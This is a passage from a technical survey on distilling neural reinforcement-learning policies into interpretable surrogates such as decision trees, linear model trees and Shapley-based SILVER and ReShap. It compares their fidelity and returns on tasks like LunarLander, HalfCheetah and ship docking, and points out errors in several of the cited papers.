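| LunarLander (continuous) | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |

On most tasks the trees come close to their teachers, but they reach only 46% of the teacher's return on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and 56% on HalfCheetah. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably responsible. The earlier HalfCheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues fits this explanation, since it had about 4,900 leaves and nearly matched its teacher, although that teacher was much weaker. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) states the general problem that distillation gives a bad policy when a tree can't approximate the teacher well, however good the teacher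 is.

On the discrete-action version of LunarLander, the tree scored 84 points more than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. Whatever the cause, the tree must act differently from the teacher in states that affect the score.

Continuous actions are hard for these trees because each leaf can output only one value. Suppose the teacher's action equals one feature s between −1 and 1. With m leaves of equal width, the mean squared error is 1/(3m²), so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 requires 58 leaves. A single leaf with a linear formula would have no error.

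### Pruning

Ringer and Tokic then shrank the trees. The simplest step merges two neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour. They also compared three ways of pruning. One limits the depth of the tree, and another turns a node into a leaf when most of its states have the same action. The third counts how often the running policy visits each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. It then runs the policy again and keeps the change only if the return hasn't fallen too far. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

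This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash. The check plays a similar role to the critic in VIPER but needs only the environment. The method with the check did best of the three on most tasks.

On LunarLander with continuous actions, it produced these trees along the way:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 ± 110.2 |
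| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves has 97% fewer leaves than the original, and its return is only 13% lower. Some of its high return may be luck, because removing one more leaf lowers the average by 38 points and the spread is very large. The five published trees with 29 to 33 leaves average 187 points, about 71% of the teacher's return and below the 200 that count as a solution. Anyone who picks the best tree from such a list should test it again on new episodes.

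Pruning also makes a tree agree with its teacher less often, which the return doesn't measure. Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut by its effect on the return, and do not report how often the pruned trees still choose the teacher's action.

Kinská and colleagues can guarantee how much performance a smaller tree loses, but they need a complete model of the environment with finitely many states. In their example, a robot crosses a hillside to reach a repair site and sometimes slides downhill into obstacles. A tree that reproduces the optimal policy in every state has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that can't affect the result, such as those for places the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21 nodes without loss. If the user accepts a 0.001 lower chance of success, five nodes are enough, because most of the original tree dealt with situations that rarely arise. The five-node tree sends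 the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. A complete finite model is usually unavailable for a neural policy in a physics simulator, so the analyst has to rely on test episodes.

### Better features, smaller trees

A tree that tests one feature at a time needs many leaves to approximate a diagonal border closely. Suppose the teacher's action in a square depends on whether x is greater than y. A tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by cutting the square into 25 vertical strips and splitting each strip once horizontally. This takes 50 leaves and still gets 1% of the area wrong. A tree that can test x − y needs two leaves and makes no errors.

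Al-Tamari and Kadour used this idea to distil the pole-balancing network with 67,000 weights mentioned in the first section. They added a feature to the four original ones:

urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

where K is a constant. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back has a low urgency, and one that leans right and is still falling has a high one. Control engineers have long combined an error and its rate of change in this way. The researchers also added noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the data would show how it recovers from near-falls.

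The resulting tree is at most seven tests deep, so it has at most 128 leaves. Like the teacher, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes. It balanced the pole less smoothly, because it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces while the teacher network adjusts the force gradually. On a real machine, this rapid switching would wear out the motor. The paper reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians to either side, which can't be right, because an episode ends once the pole tilts 0.21 radians.

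Al-Tamari and Kadour don't report a tree without the urgency feature, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to that feature and how much to the noisy recordings. In the drone experiment, which included such a comparison, the designed features raised fidelity by almost 20 percentage points at the same depth. In both cases, people who understood the task did part of the explaining by designing features before the algorithm started.

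### Tracing a decision and grasping the whole

A drone's tree with 1,800 leaves makes each decision with at most 15 tests. An investigator who wants to know why a drone turned left at a certain moment can read the conditions along the path in a minute or two. But nobody can learn what the drone generally does by reading all 1,800 paths, and a team of five drones has 9,000.

Kohler and colleagues write that VIPER's trees are explainable in the sense that people can always list the rules behind an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves to predict what it will do. Farooq and Iqbal accept this and treat the full trees as input for the model checker. For human auditors, they propose extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the leaves where collisions are likely.

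The number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic point out that a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features, and they leave the question to future user studies. The form of the tests also affects readability, and two variants use more complicated tests so that they need fewer of them.

Soft decision trees replace the yes-or-no answer at each node with a probability. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into the probability of taking the right-hand branch. With the usual logistic function, a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible outputs. The tree's output changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. To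 explain a decision, one lists the weighted sums on the path to the most probable leaf.

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that plays a Mario game into such trees. They inspected the weights of each node to see which inputs lead to which actions, and described the result as preliminary steps towards interpreting the policy. Each node's test involves every input, so it is harder to read than a test like "velocity above 0". If a state has a 55% chance of taking the right branch at some node, the path along that branch also explains only part of the output, unless the tree uses only the most probable leaf to choose the action.

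Oblique trees also use yes-or-no tests, but each test can combine several features. INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, restricts these tests to single features and differences between two features. In Pong, a test might compare the height of the ball with the height of the paddle, which is easier to understand than a general weighted sum. The difference between a player's current and previous positions also gives the player's speed. The method then prints the tree as a short Python program.

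With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. Trees that tested only single features performed far worse, even with many nodes. But no tree of this size could control Walker2d or Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. On HalfCheetah, Kohler and colleagues report that their trees matched the teacher. Ringer and Tokic used their distillation procedure but reached only 56% with up to 1,024 leaves, and neither paper explains the difference.

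A short program is easy to correct as well as to read. The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests because the opponent nearly always follows the ball, but this fails when the opponent stands still. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, and the program then also played well against an opponent that stops moving after each return. They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate the Pong policies of four methods, and INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. These ratings don't measure whether the participants could predict what a policy would do.

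On Tennis, no single program with up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. The teacher plays differently on the two sides of the net, so the researchers divided the states by hand according to which player is higher on the screen and extracted a 32-node program for each group. Together, the two programs did better than a single 64-node program.

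## Decision trees with a linear model in each leaf

A linear model tree splits the state space with one-feature tests, like an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action. It differs from Voronoi partitioning, which uses formulas of the same form, only in that its regions are boxes instead of cells around codewords. Building a tree that imitates actions requires only recorded states and the teacher's actions in them.

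### Growing a tree on six points

The usual algorithm chooses splits one at a time, as CART does. But for each feature and threshold it tries, it fits a linear formula to the states on each side by least squares and adds up the squared errors. It keeps the split with the smallest total. It stops when the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves, or when no split both reduces the error and leaves enough states on each side.

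Suppose a single feature s takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the teacher's actions there are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The best single line is flat at 1, with a total squared error of 4. There are five places to split:

| Threshold | Error with a line on each side | Error with a constant on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | **2.80** |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 3.25 |
| 2.5 | **0** | 4.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.30 | 3.25 |
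| 4.5 | 1.90 | **2.80** |

The linear model tree splits at 2.5 and predicts the action as s on the left and 5 − s on the right. This split doesn't reduce an ordinary tree's error, because the mean action is 1 on both sides, so the ordinary tree cuts off a single state at one end instead. An algorithm that fits lines in the leaves should therefore also fit them when choosing splits, even though this takes longer.

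Raymaekers and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* that trees with linear leaves are more prone than ordinary regression trees to overfitting and to errors outside the recorded range. With one feature, a line fits any two states perfectly, and with n features, a linear formula usually fits n + 1 states perfectly, so a small leaf can have no error on its recorded states and still be wrong everywhere else. A linear leaf can also give actions beyond those in the recordings, which a constant leaf can't. For example, the formula 5 − s gives −3 at s = 8, far below any recorded action.

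### Imitating values instead of actions

The first linear model trees for deep reinforcement learning predicted Q-values. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) starts from a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q for each of a few discrete actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. The surrogate uses a separate tree to predict Q for each action, and also picks the action with the highest prediction. Bruninx and colleagues call this value-based distillation, as opposed to policy-based distillation, which copies the actions directly.

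The formulas then show how the expected return depends on the features, not how the action does. Suppose that in some part of the valley the tree for pushing right predicts −40 + 100v and the tree for pushing left predicts −41 + 130v. The difference between the two predictions is 1 − 30v, so the car pushes right only if v is below about 0.033. A reader who looks only at the first formula, where velocity has a positive weight, may wrongly conclude that higher velocity favors pushing right. To explain a single decision, a reader has to find the leaf that applies in every tree and subtract the formulas.

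A Linear Model U-Tree grows while the teacher plays. The algorithm labels each new state with the teacher's Q-values and sends it to a leaf of the tree for the action taken. After each batch, it adjusts the leaves' formulas by gradient descent. If a leaf's formula doesn't improve enough, the algorithm splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance in Q on the two sides. This is the rule for constant leaves, so on the six points above it would cut off one end instead of splitting at 2.5. Liu and colleagues preferred this rule because it was fast and worked well in their tests.

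They tested two sources of data. In "experience training", the trees learn from everything the DQN did during its own training, including its early mistakes. In "active play", they learn from 30,000 steps of the finished DQN, which at first acts mostly at random and then increasingly follows its own policy. The baselines were CART, the older M5 algorithm with constant or linear leaves, and two versions of an online model tree, which did poorly. These are the main results on two tasks:

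| Surrogate | Mountain Car: error in Q | Leaves | Return | Cart Pole: error in Q | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.28 | 1,772 | −157 | 16.0 | 55,531 | 101 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.27 | 780 | −200 | 25.7 | 615 | 66 |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.18 | 240 | −179 | 19.1 | 155 | 50 |
| U-Tree, experience training | 0.47 | 621 | −155 | 13.8 | 658 | 146 |
| U-Tree, active play | 0.48 | 453 | −150 | 14.2 | 416 | 148 |
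| Teacher | – | – | −126 | – | – | 176 |

On Mountain Car, M5 with linear leaves had the smallest error in Q but played worse than the U-Tree. Each step loses one point, and a single wrong push probably delays the car by only a step or two, so an average error of half a point per prediction can easily change which action ranks highest. On the third task, the video game Flappy Bird, the U-Tree trained through active play scored 103 from raw pixels, compared with 123 for the teacher and 79 for the best baseline.

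Liu and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor play to the experience data, because CART and M5 fit the teacher's early mistakes as closely as its later play, whereas the U-Tree fits the most recent steps best. If so, part of the U-Tree's advantage comes from its data, not its structure. Liu and colleagues left CART and M5 out of active play because these algorithms can't learn from a stream, but an analyst could save the 30,000 steps and fit any tree to them afterwards to see how much the new algorithm itself contributes.

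The published rules for Mountain Car are easy to follow. In one box, where the car has almost stopped on the left slope, pushing right has the highest average Q, −29.4. But the rules list these averages instead of the linear formulas, so they look like an ordinary tree with constant leaves.

### Pruning and the robustness of the teacher

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) repeated the active-play experiment with new teachers. For each of three tasks, they trained two DQNs to about the same score but trained one for at least 1,000 episodes longer. They added random noise to each DQN's Q-values until its score dropped, and called the one that tolerated more noise the more robust. The third task was Acrobot, in which a two-link chain has to swing up to a given height.

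| Task | Teachers | Trees from the less robust teacher | Trees from the more robust teacher | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500, 500 | 15 to 19 | 54 to 75 | 21 |
| Mountain Car | −147, −141 | −200 | −155 to −153 | −200 |
| Acrobot | −78, −75 | −397 to −306 | −352 to −247 | −500 |

The ranges cover trees with and without two kinds of pruning. On Cart Pole every tree failed badly, although Ringer and Tokic reached 488 with an ordinary tree that imitates actions. A likely reason is that Q hardly depends on the action there. With γ = 0.99, balancing the pole indefinitely is worth 100, and a teacher that can recover from any single wrong push gives nearly the same value to both actions. The published thresholds imply that the two teachers tolerated noise of only about ±0.24 and ±0.44 in their Q-values, while the trees' median errors were between 1.1 and 3.3.

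In Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, no discounted return can be lower than −100, but the trees' median errors in Q range from 131 to 497. The teachers also kept playing well with noise of roughly ±75 and ±110, which would have swamped any realistic estimates. The teachers' Q-values must have been far from the actual returns, even though they ranked the actions well enough to drive the car. A tree that copied these values perfectly would give the wrong expected return in every state.

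Green and Sheppard pruned their trees from the bottom up. They kept the formula of every node that had been split, ran 30,000 new steps through the tree, and removed a group of leaves whenever the formula above them predicted Q better than they did. For the less robust Cart Pole teacher, this reduced the average number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error from 3.3 to 1.2, but the return stayed at the level of random play. Refusing to split leaves whose error was already small made little difference. Changing the initial weights of new leaves helped more. Liu and colleagues let new leaves inherit their parent's weights, but Green and Sheppard got much better results by starting from small random weights.

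Green and Sheppard conclude that a robust teacher is usually easier to imitate. That is plausible, because an inaccurate surrogate drifts into states where a fragile teacher has no good action to copy. But they compared only one pair of teachers per task, so any other difference between the two could also explain the result. They also suggest training the teacher further on the states the trees reach. This might give a better controller and a closer match, but the tree would then explain the retrained teacher instead of the original.

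### A ship that docks itself

The most detailed application is to a simulated ship in Trondheim harbour. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) used linear model trees to approximate a network of about 166,000 weights that steers the ship to its berth from up to 400 metres away. The state has nine features: the forward and sideways distances to the berth, the error in heading, three velocities, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and whether the ship has hit anything. The network sets five controls: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern, and the sideways force of a third thruster at the bow.

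The tree imitates these actions directly, with five formulas in each leaf. Gjærum and colleagues first fitted it to randomly sampled states. They then let it steer, added states from the episodes in which it crashed, and fitted it again. The resulting tree had 681 leaves and crashed about 3% more often than the network.

A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), set a fixed order in which the algorithm may use the features. The algorithm tries the position and heading relative to the berth first, then the nearest obstacle, and then the velocities. This order follows the logic of ship guidance systems and made the repeated sampling unnecessary.

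| Tree | Leaves | Deepest leaf | Mean error, as a share of each control's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 15 tests | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Free choice of features | 467 | 16 tests | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Fixed order | 100 | 11 tests | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Fixed order | 312 | 12 tests | 1.3% to 2.1% |

The tree with 100 leaves is more accurate than the one with 467. The fixed order leaves fewer options for each split, which can't improve any single split on the training data, so it must help by leading to better splits further down or by reducing overfitting. The 681-leaf tree is harder to compare, because its test stopped each episode at step 800 to exclude the easy period after the ship arrived, and the follow-up doesn't mention such a limit.

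An average error of 2% doesn't show whether the ship docks. If a thruster gives no force, its angle can be completely wrong without any effect, but small errors in several thrusters can add up to a large error in the total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces, which were similar, and the ship's path from selected starting points. From one difficult start, according to the text, both trees with a fixed order docked and the 467-leaf tree hit the harbour, but the captions label all three runs as failures. The follow-up gives no overall success rate for the newer trees.

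None of these trees is small enough to grasp as a whole, as Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge. The one with 312 leaves contains about 14,000 numbers in its formulas alone. They use it to explain single decisions while the network steers the ship. From the formula in the current leaf, they calculate a share for each feature:

importance of feature j = wⱼsⱼ / Σᵢ |wᵢsᵢ|

If the terms of a formula are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2, the shares are 60%, −20% and 20%. The tests on the way to the leaf don't count toward the shares, and a leaf with a constant action gives no explanation. The shares also depend on where each feature has its zero. When the ship has arrived, its distances to the berth are close to 0 and get almost no importance, however large their weights are. In the first docking paper, the obstacle features ranked as most important at this stage. The researchers accepted this because these features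 were changing while the distances stayed constant. But the obstacle features would have ranked highest even if the slightest drift from the berth had caused a strong correction.

### Explanations for developers and seafarers

LIME and SHAP, which also calculates a contribution for each feature, run the network on many altered states for each explanation, and some of these states may be physically impossible. In *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021) applied both methods and a linear model tree to the same ship. Citing that study, Gjærum and colleagues report that methods that fit a new model for each explanation are often too slow to use during operation. A tree takes time to build, but each explanation then requires only a few tests and one formula.

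The follow-up proposes one display for developers and another for seafarers. A developer can study a simulation without time pressure, and so gets plots of every state, action and importance share at each step. A seafarer has to decide quickly whether to intervene, so the display shows the thrusters' forces on a drawing of the ship and combines the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. It adds up each group's importance over all five controls. No seafarers or developers tested the displays, and the researchers say they should be tested.

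A tree can also help answer "what if" questions. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm searches the leaves for a state close to the current one but with a clearly different action. It then runs the network on that state to get the network's own action, so the answer is true of the network even if the tree is inaccurate there. The search took 0.036 seconds on average for the ship's 312-leaf tree and 0.21 seconds for a 220-leaf tree that imitates a pendulum controller.

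The search starts with the leaves that are nearest in the tree, which are not always nearest in the state space. If the first test separates two almost identical states, they are as far apart in the tree as possible, so the search may miss the closest alternative. The search can also return impossible states. The pendulum's state includes the horizontal and vertical position of its tip, which moves on a circle, so changing only one coordinate usually takes the tip off the circle. Describing the pendulum by its angle avoids this problem.

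### Jumps at the borders

The surrogate's action usually jumps at the border between two leaves, because the formula changes there. In the six-point example, the formulas s and 5 − s both give 2.5 at the threshold of 2.5, so there is no jump. But with a threshold of 2.2, which fits the six states equally well, the action jumps from 2.2 to 2.8. We can't tell from the recordings which threshold is better, because they contain no states between 2 and 3.

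With more features, a smooth border is unlikely. Suppose the border is at sⱼ = t. The difference between the two formulas there is

g₁(s) − g₂(s) = Σᵢ (w₁ᵢ − w₂ᵢ) sᵢ + b₁ − b₂

The difference between the two formulas can be 0 along the whole border only if they have the same weight for every feature except sⱼ. Separate regressions will hardly ever produce such weights. The same problem affects Voronoi cells and support vector cuts, where the formulas also have to agree along the entire border.

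Jumps are most harmful when the surrogate controls the machine. If one leaf's formula accelerates a ship just below a certain speed and the neighbouring leaf's formula slows it just above that speed, the ship can cross the border repeatedly, and its thrusters switch back and forth. Al-Tamari and Kadour measure this switching for the pole-balancing tree with constant leaves by how often the force changes sign. Linear formulas can make the jumps smaller but don't remove them.

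Gjærum and colleagues observed that the tree's actions changed abruptly when the ship's state moved into another leaf, and that the importance shares also changed quickly. The docking network stays in control, so these jumps affect only the explanation. A seafarer could see "obstacle" replace "velocity" as the main reason even though neither the situation nor the network's action had changed much.

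Inherited weights should make neighbouring formulas more similar, which Liu and colleagues give as an advantage, but Green and Sheppard discarded these weights because they performed poorly. Smoothness also isn't always desirable. A Mountain Car teacher may switch from full throttle left to full throttle right within a narrow range of velocities, and a surrogate without jumps would blur the switch.

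### New data, new tree

A small change in the data can produce a different tree. In the six-point example, if the teacher's action at s = 3 is 3 instead of 2, the best threshold moves from 2.5 to 3.5. The left leaf's formula, s, now applies up to s = 3.5, where the action drops from 3.5 to 1.5. At s = 3.2, the tree's action changes from 1.8 to 3.2. In a larger tree, a change in the first test also changes which states reach every later test.

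Gjærum and colleagues found their first algorithm very sensitive to the data. It also varies the thresholds slightly at random to explore more trees, so it can produce different trees from the same recordings. They built ten trees in succession and kept the ninth, which did best on separate test data. This is a reasonable way to choose an accurate surrogate, but it doesn't justify assuming that the network uses the features in the order the tree tests them. Fixing the order made the trees less sensitive to the data, but the designers chose that order, so the fact that the tree tests the berth before the obstacles reveals nothing about the network.

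Optimising the whole tree at once avoids the weaknesses of choosing one split at a time. In *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, Mitrai (2025) finds the splits and formulas together and proves that no other tree of the permitted form fits the data better. The formulas can be nonlinear. The teacher is a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of a chemical reactor. The trees predicted its actions more accurately and controlled the reactor better than existing interpretable models. But the best tree may differ from one set of recordings to the next, so optimising the whole tree doesn't by itself make the explanation stable.

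The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) still cites the docking work as a way to get counterfactual explanations for robots with several continuous controls. However, direct comparisons with newer methods are scarce. Deproost and colleagues cite Liu, Gjærum, and Green and Sheppard in their critic-driven paper but did not run a linear model tree on their own teachers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares single linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks on tasks that include Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but it does not test linear model trees. On HalfCheetah, Ringer and Tokic's trees with constant leaves fell far short of the teacher, so linear leaves might help there.

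## Clustering states by feature importance: SILVER and ReShap

SILVER groups states in which the same features push the teacher's action in the same direction, whereas the methods in the previous sections group states that are close together or on the same side of a cut. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) proposed SILVER for teachers with discrete actions in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. It requires recorded states and query access to the teacher, but no critic.

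### Sharing out the credit for an action

SILVER measures each feature's influence with Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the teacher's action in a state and its average action.

Suppose an analyst knows only some features of a state. The best guess at the action is then the teacher's average action over all the states it visits that match the known features. Write v(C) for this average when the analyst knows the set of features C. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the guess when the analyst learns that feature, averaged over every order in which the n features could become known:

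φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C that don't contain i.

In a simplified Mountain Car with four equally common states, the teacher pushes left (−1) only if the car is in the valley and moving left, and otherwise pushes right (1).

| Position | Moving | Action | Value of position | Value of velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valley | left | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
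| valley | right | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| left slope | left | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| left slope | right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average action is 0.5. For the state in the first row, an analyst who learns the position first changes the guess from 0.5 to 0, the average for the valley. Learning the velocity then changes it from 0 to −1. In the other order, velocity accounts for a change of −0.5 and position for −1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a value of −0.75. The values always add up to the action minus the average action, here −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

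Li and colleagues average over states that the teacher actually visits, which avoids combinations of feature values that can't occur. They take this approach from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, who found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 4 in the example to 16 for CartPole and 65,536 for a state with 16 features. SHAP, a widely used family of approximations, therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets, as Saulières explains. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) still consider the amount of computation an obstacle and propose a faster approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

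### From Shapley vectors to a linear border

SILVER computes a vector of Shapley values for all features in each recorded state, then uses k-means to sort the vectors into as many groups as there are actions. For each pair of groups, it looks for a vector about equally far from both centres and looks up the corresponding state in a stored table. It assumes that this state lies near the teacher's boundary between actions. Linear regression then fits a boundary through these states, and the surrogate takes one action on each side of it.

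The published description is incomplete. The formula for border points minimises the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, not the absolute value of that difference, so it would pick a vector far on one side instead of one in the middle. The pseudocode also finds only one point per pair of groups. With two actions there is only one pair, and a single point does not determine a border, so the experiments must have used more points.

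Li and colleagues argue that there is exactly one border between two groups of Shapley vectors and that all vectors are equally far from it. With two actions, a state's Shapley values can add up to only two numbers, −1.5 and 0.5 in the example. The vectors therefore lie on two parallel lines, or parallel planes if there are more features, and the border runs between them. Li and colleagues place the border where the sum equals the average action plus half the gap between the two actions. In the example that is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is larger than both sums, so the border does not separate the groups. It should be at −0.5, which is the midpoint of the two actions minus the average action.

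This error is easy to fix, but the corrected argument proves little. Any parallel line between the two groups separates them, as do many tilted ones, and only the requirement of equal distances picks out one border. Because the sum of a state's Shapley values is the action minus a constant, the state's side of the border depends only on the action the teacher took. In the example, the best division into two groups separates the one push to the left from the three pushes to the right. Sorting the recordings by action would give the same groups without any Shapley values.

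The argument also undermines the search for border points. If all vectors are equally far from the border, as the four states in the example are, none is a better border point than any other. In real data the distances will usually differ, because the centres also differ in how credit is divided among the features. But the search then selects states with an intermediate division of credit, which need not be close to where the teacher switches actions.

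K-means may not even separate the states by action. With actions numbered 0 and 1 and four features, the planes for the two actions are only 0.5 apart. If credit shifts between features by more than that across states, k-means may instead group states by which feature gets the credit.

### CartPole and Mountain Car

Li and colleagues tested three teachers on each task, trained with the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. The surrogate pushes left if the formula is positive and right otherwise:

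| Teacher | CartPole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 | 0.013x − v + 0.0033 |
| PPO | −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014 | 0.35x − v − 0.3 |
| A2C | −0.4875x − 0.9811v − 1.09θ − ω | 0.003x − v − 0.12 |

Here x and v are the position and velocity of the cart or car, and θ and ω are the angle and angular velocity of the pole.

The CartPole formulas make sense. When the cart stands still in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians, the PPO formula gives about −0.05, so the surrogate pushes right, under the pole. If the pole is already swinging back at 0.08 radians per second, the formula gives 0.03 and the surrogate pushes left. The surrogate also tends to push right even when the cart is already right of centre. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart then moves back left to catch it.

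All three surrogates earned the maximum of 500 points over ten episodes. However, CartPole is an easy test, since VIPER needed only a tree with a single split for a perfect score on a version of it. Li and colleagues also did not compare SILVER with the obvious alternative, a linear formula fitted directly to the recorded states and actions. *ReShap*, a later paper, makes this comparison on CartPole and finds similar performance for all three algorithms. The comparison is imperfect, because its SILVER formulas are identical to those of Li and colleagues and so probably come from the original teachers, not the new ones. But nothing in either paper suggests that the Shapley values led to a better border.

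On Mountain Car, Li and colleagues report that the PPO and A2C surrogates outperformed their teachers over ten episodes, while the DQN surrogate did slightly worse than its teacher. The printed formula for the DQN surrogate is plausible because it mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. At position −0.5, it pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.003, and right otherwise.

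The other two formulas can't have produced the reported results. The position never exceeds 0.6 and the velocity never falls below −0.07, so the PPO formula is at most 0.21 + 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.02. The A2C formula is at most −0.048. Both surrogates would push right in every state, and the engine is too weak to climb the hill that way, so they would score −200, the lowest possible return. Perhaps the formulas contain misprints or apply to rescaled features. The project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, presents the PPO formula as an example of a policy that people can validate.

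The page also reports a 23% reduction in the variance of performance. If returns are normally distributed, the variance estimated from ten episodes of a single policy has a standard error of almost half its value, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the teacher about the border points

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Atari games. *MsPacman* has nine actions and *RoadRunner* has 18, so there are 36 and 153 pairs of groups, each with one border point. With so many groups, a point may be close to several of them, and its location no longer determines an action. Qian and colleagues therefore label each border state with the action the teacher takes there. They then fit a decision tree, linear regression or logistic regression to the labelled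 states.

The published border points show why the labels are necessary. If the table for the DQN teacher on *MsPacman* follows the order of the pseudocode, its first eight points all border the same group. Their labels are 6, 2, 7, 6, 6, 7, 6 and 7. If each group represented its own action, each label would be the action of either the shared group or the other group in the pair, so only the shared group's action could appear more than once, but both 6 and 7 do.

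One of the Shapley values in the same table is 362, which is too large to be a contribution to either the number of the chosen action or a probability. The action number lies between 0 and 8, so no feature can contribute more than 8 to it in either direction, and the limit for a probability is 1. The values must therefore explain some other output of the network.

The teacher's 1,000 recorded episodes supply only 36 training states for *MsPacman*, and these aren't guaranteed to lie near the places where the action changes. The trees nevertheless did well in several cases, and on *RoadRunner* they slightly outperformed the DQN and A2C teachers. Linear regression was generally the weakest. Some of its errors may come from rounding its output down to a whole action number, which turns a prediction of 6.9 into action 6.

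The surrogates also need the convolutional layers of the teacher's network to play. These layers reduce the screen image to 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers instead of the image. The layers remain unexplained.

### ReShap: training on every visited state

ReShap fits the surrogate to every state visited in 1,000 recorded episodes and the teacher's action there, and no longer uses border points. It still computes Shapley values, but only as an explanation to accompany the finished surrogate, so they don't affect the training data or the fit. ReShap therefore no longer clusters anything, and it builds surrogates by ordinary distillation.

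The experiments compare three types of surrogate. One of them, linear regression, predicts a number and rounds it to the nearest action number, which makes sense only if neighbouring numbers stand for similar actions. In LunarLander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the teacher fires left and right equally often in similar states, the regression predicts their average, 2, and fires the main engine.

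Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate linear score for each action and choosing the highest. In one LunarLander state, the scores are −1.93 for doing nothing, 0.82 for the left engine, 0.50 for the main engine and 0.62 for the right engine, so the left engine fires. Choosing the highest score divides the state space into at most four regions with straight borders and one action in each. The surrogate has only 36 numbers, nine per action.

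The results are returns as a percentage of the teacher's:

| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
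| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The table omits the A2C teachers for the two Atari games because each chose a single action in all recorded states, which any surrogate can copy. The PPO teacher for *MsPacman* apparently used only four of the nine available actions, which made its policy easier for the tree to copy.

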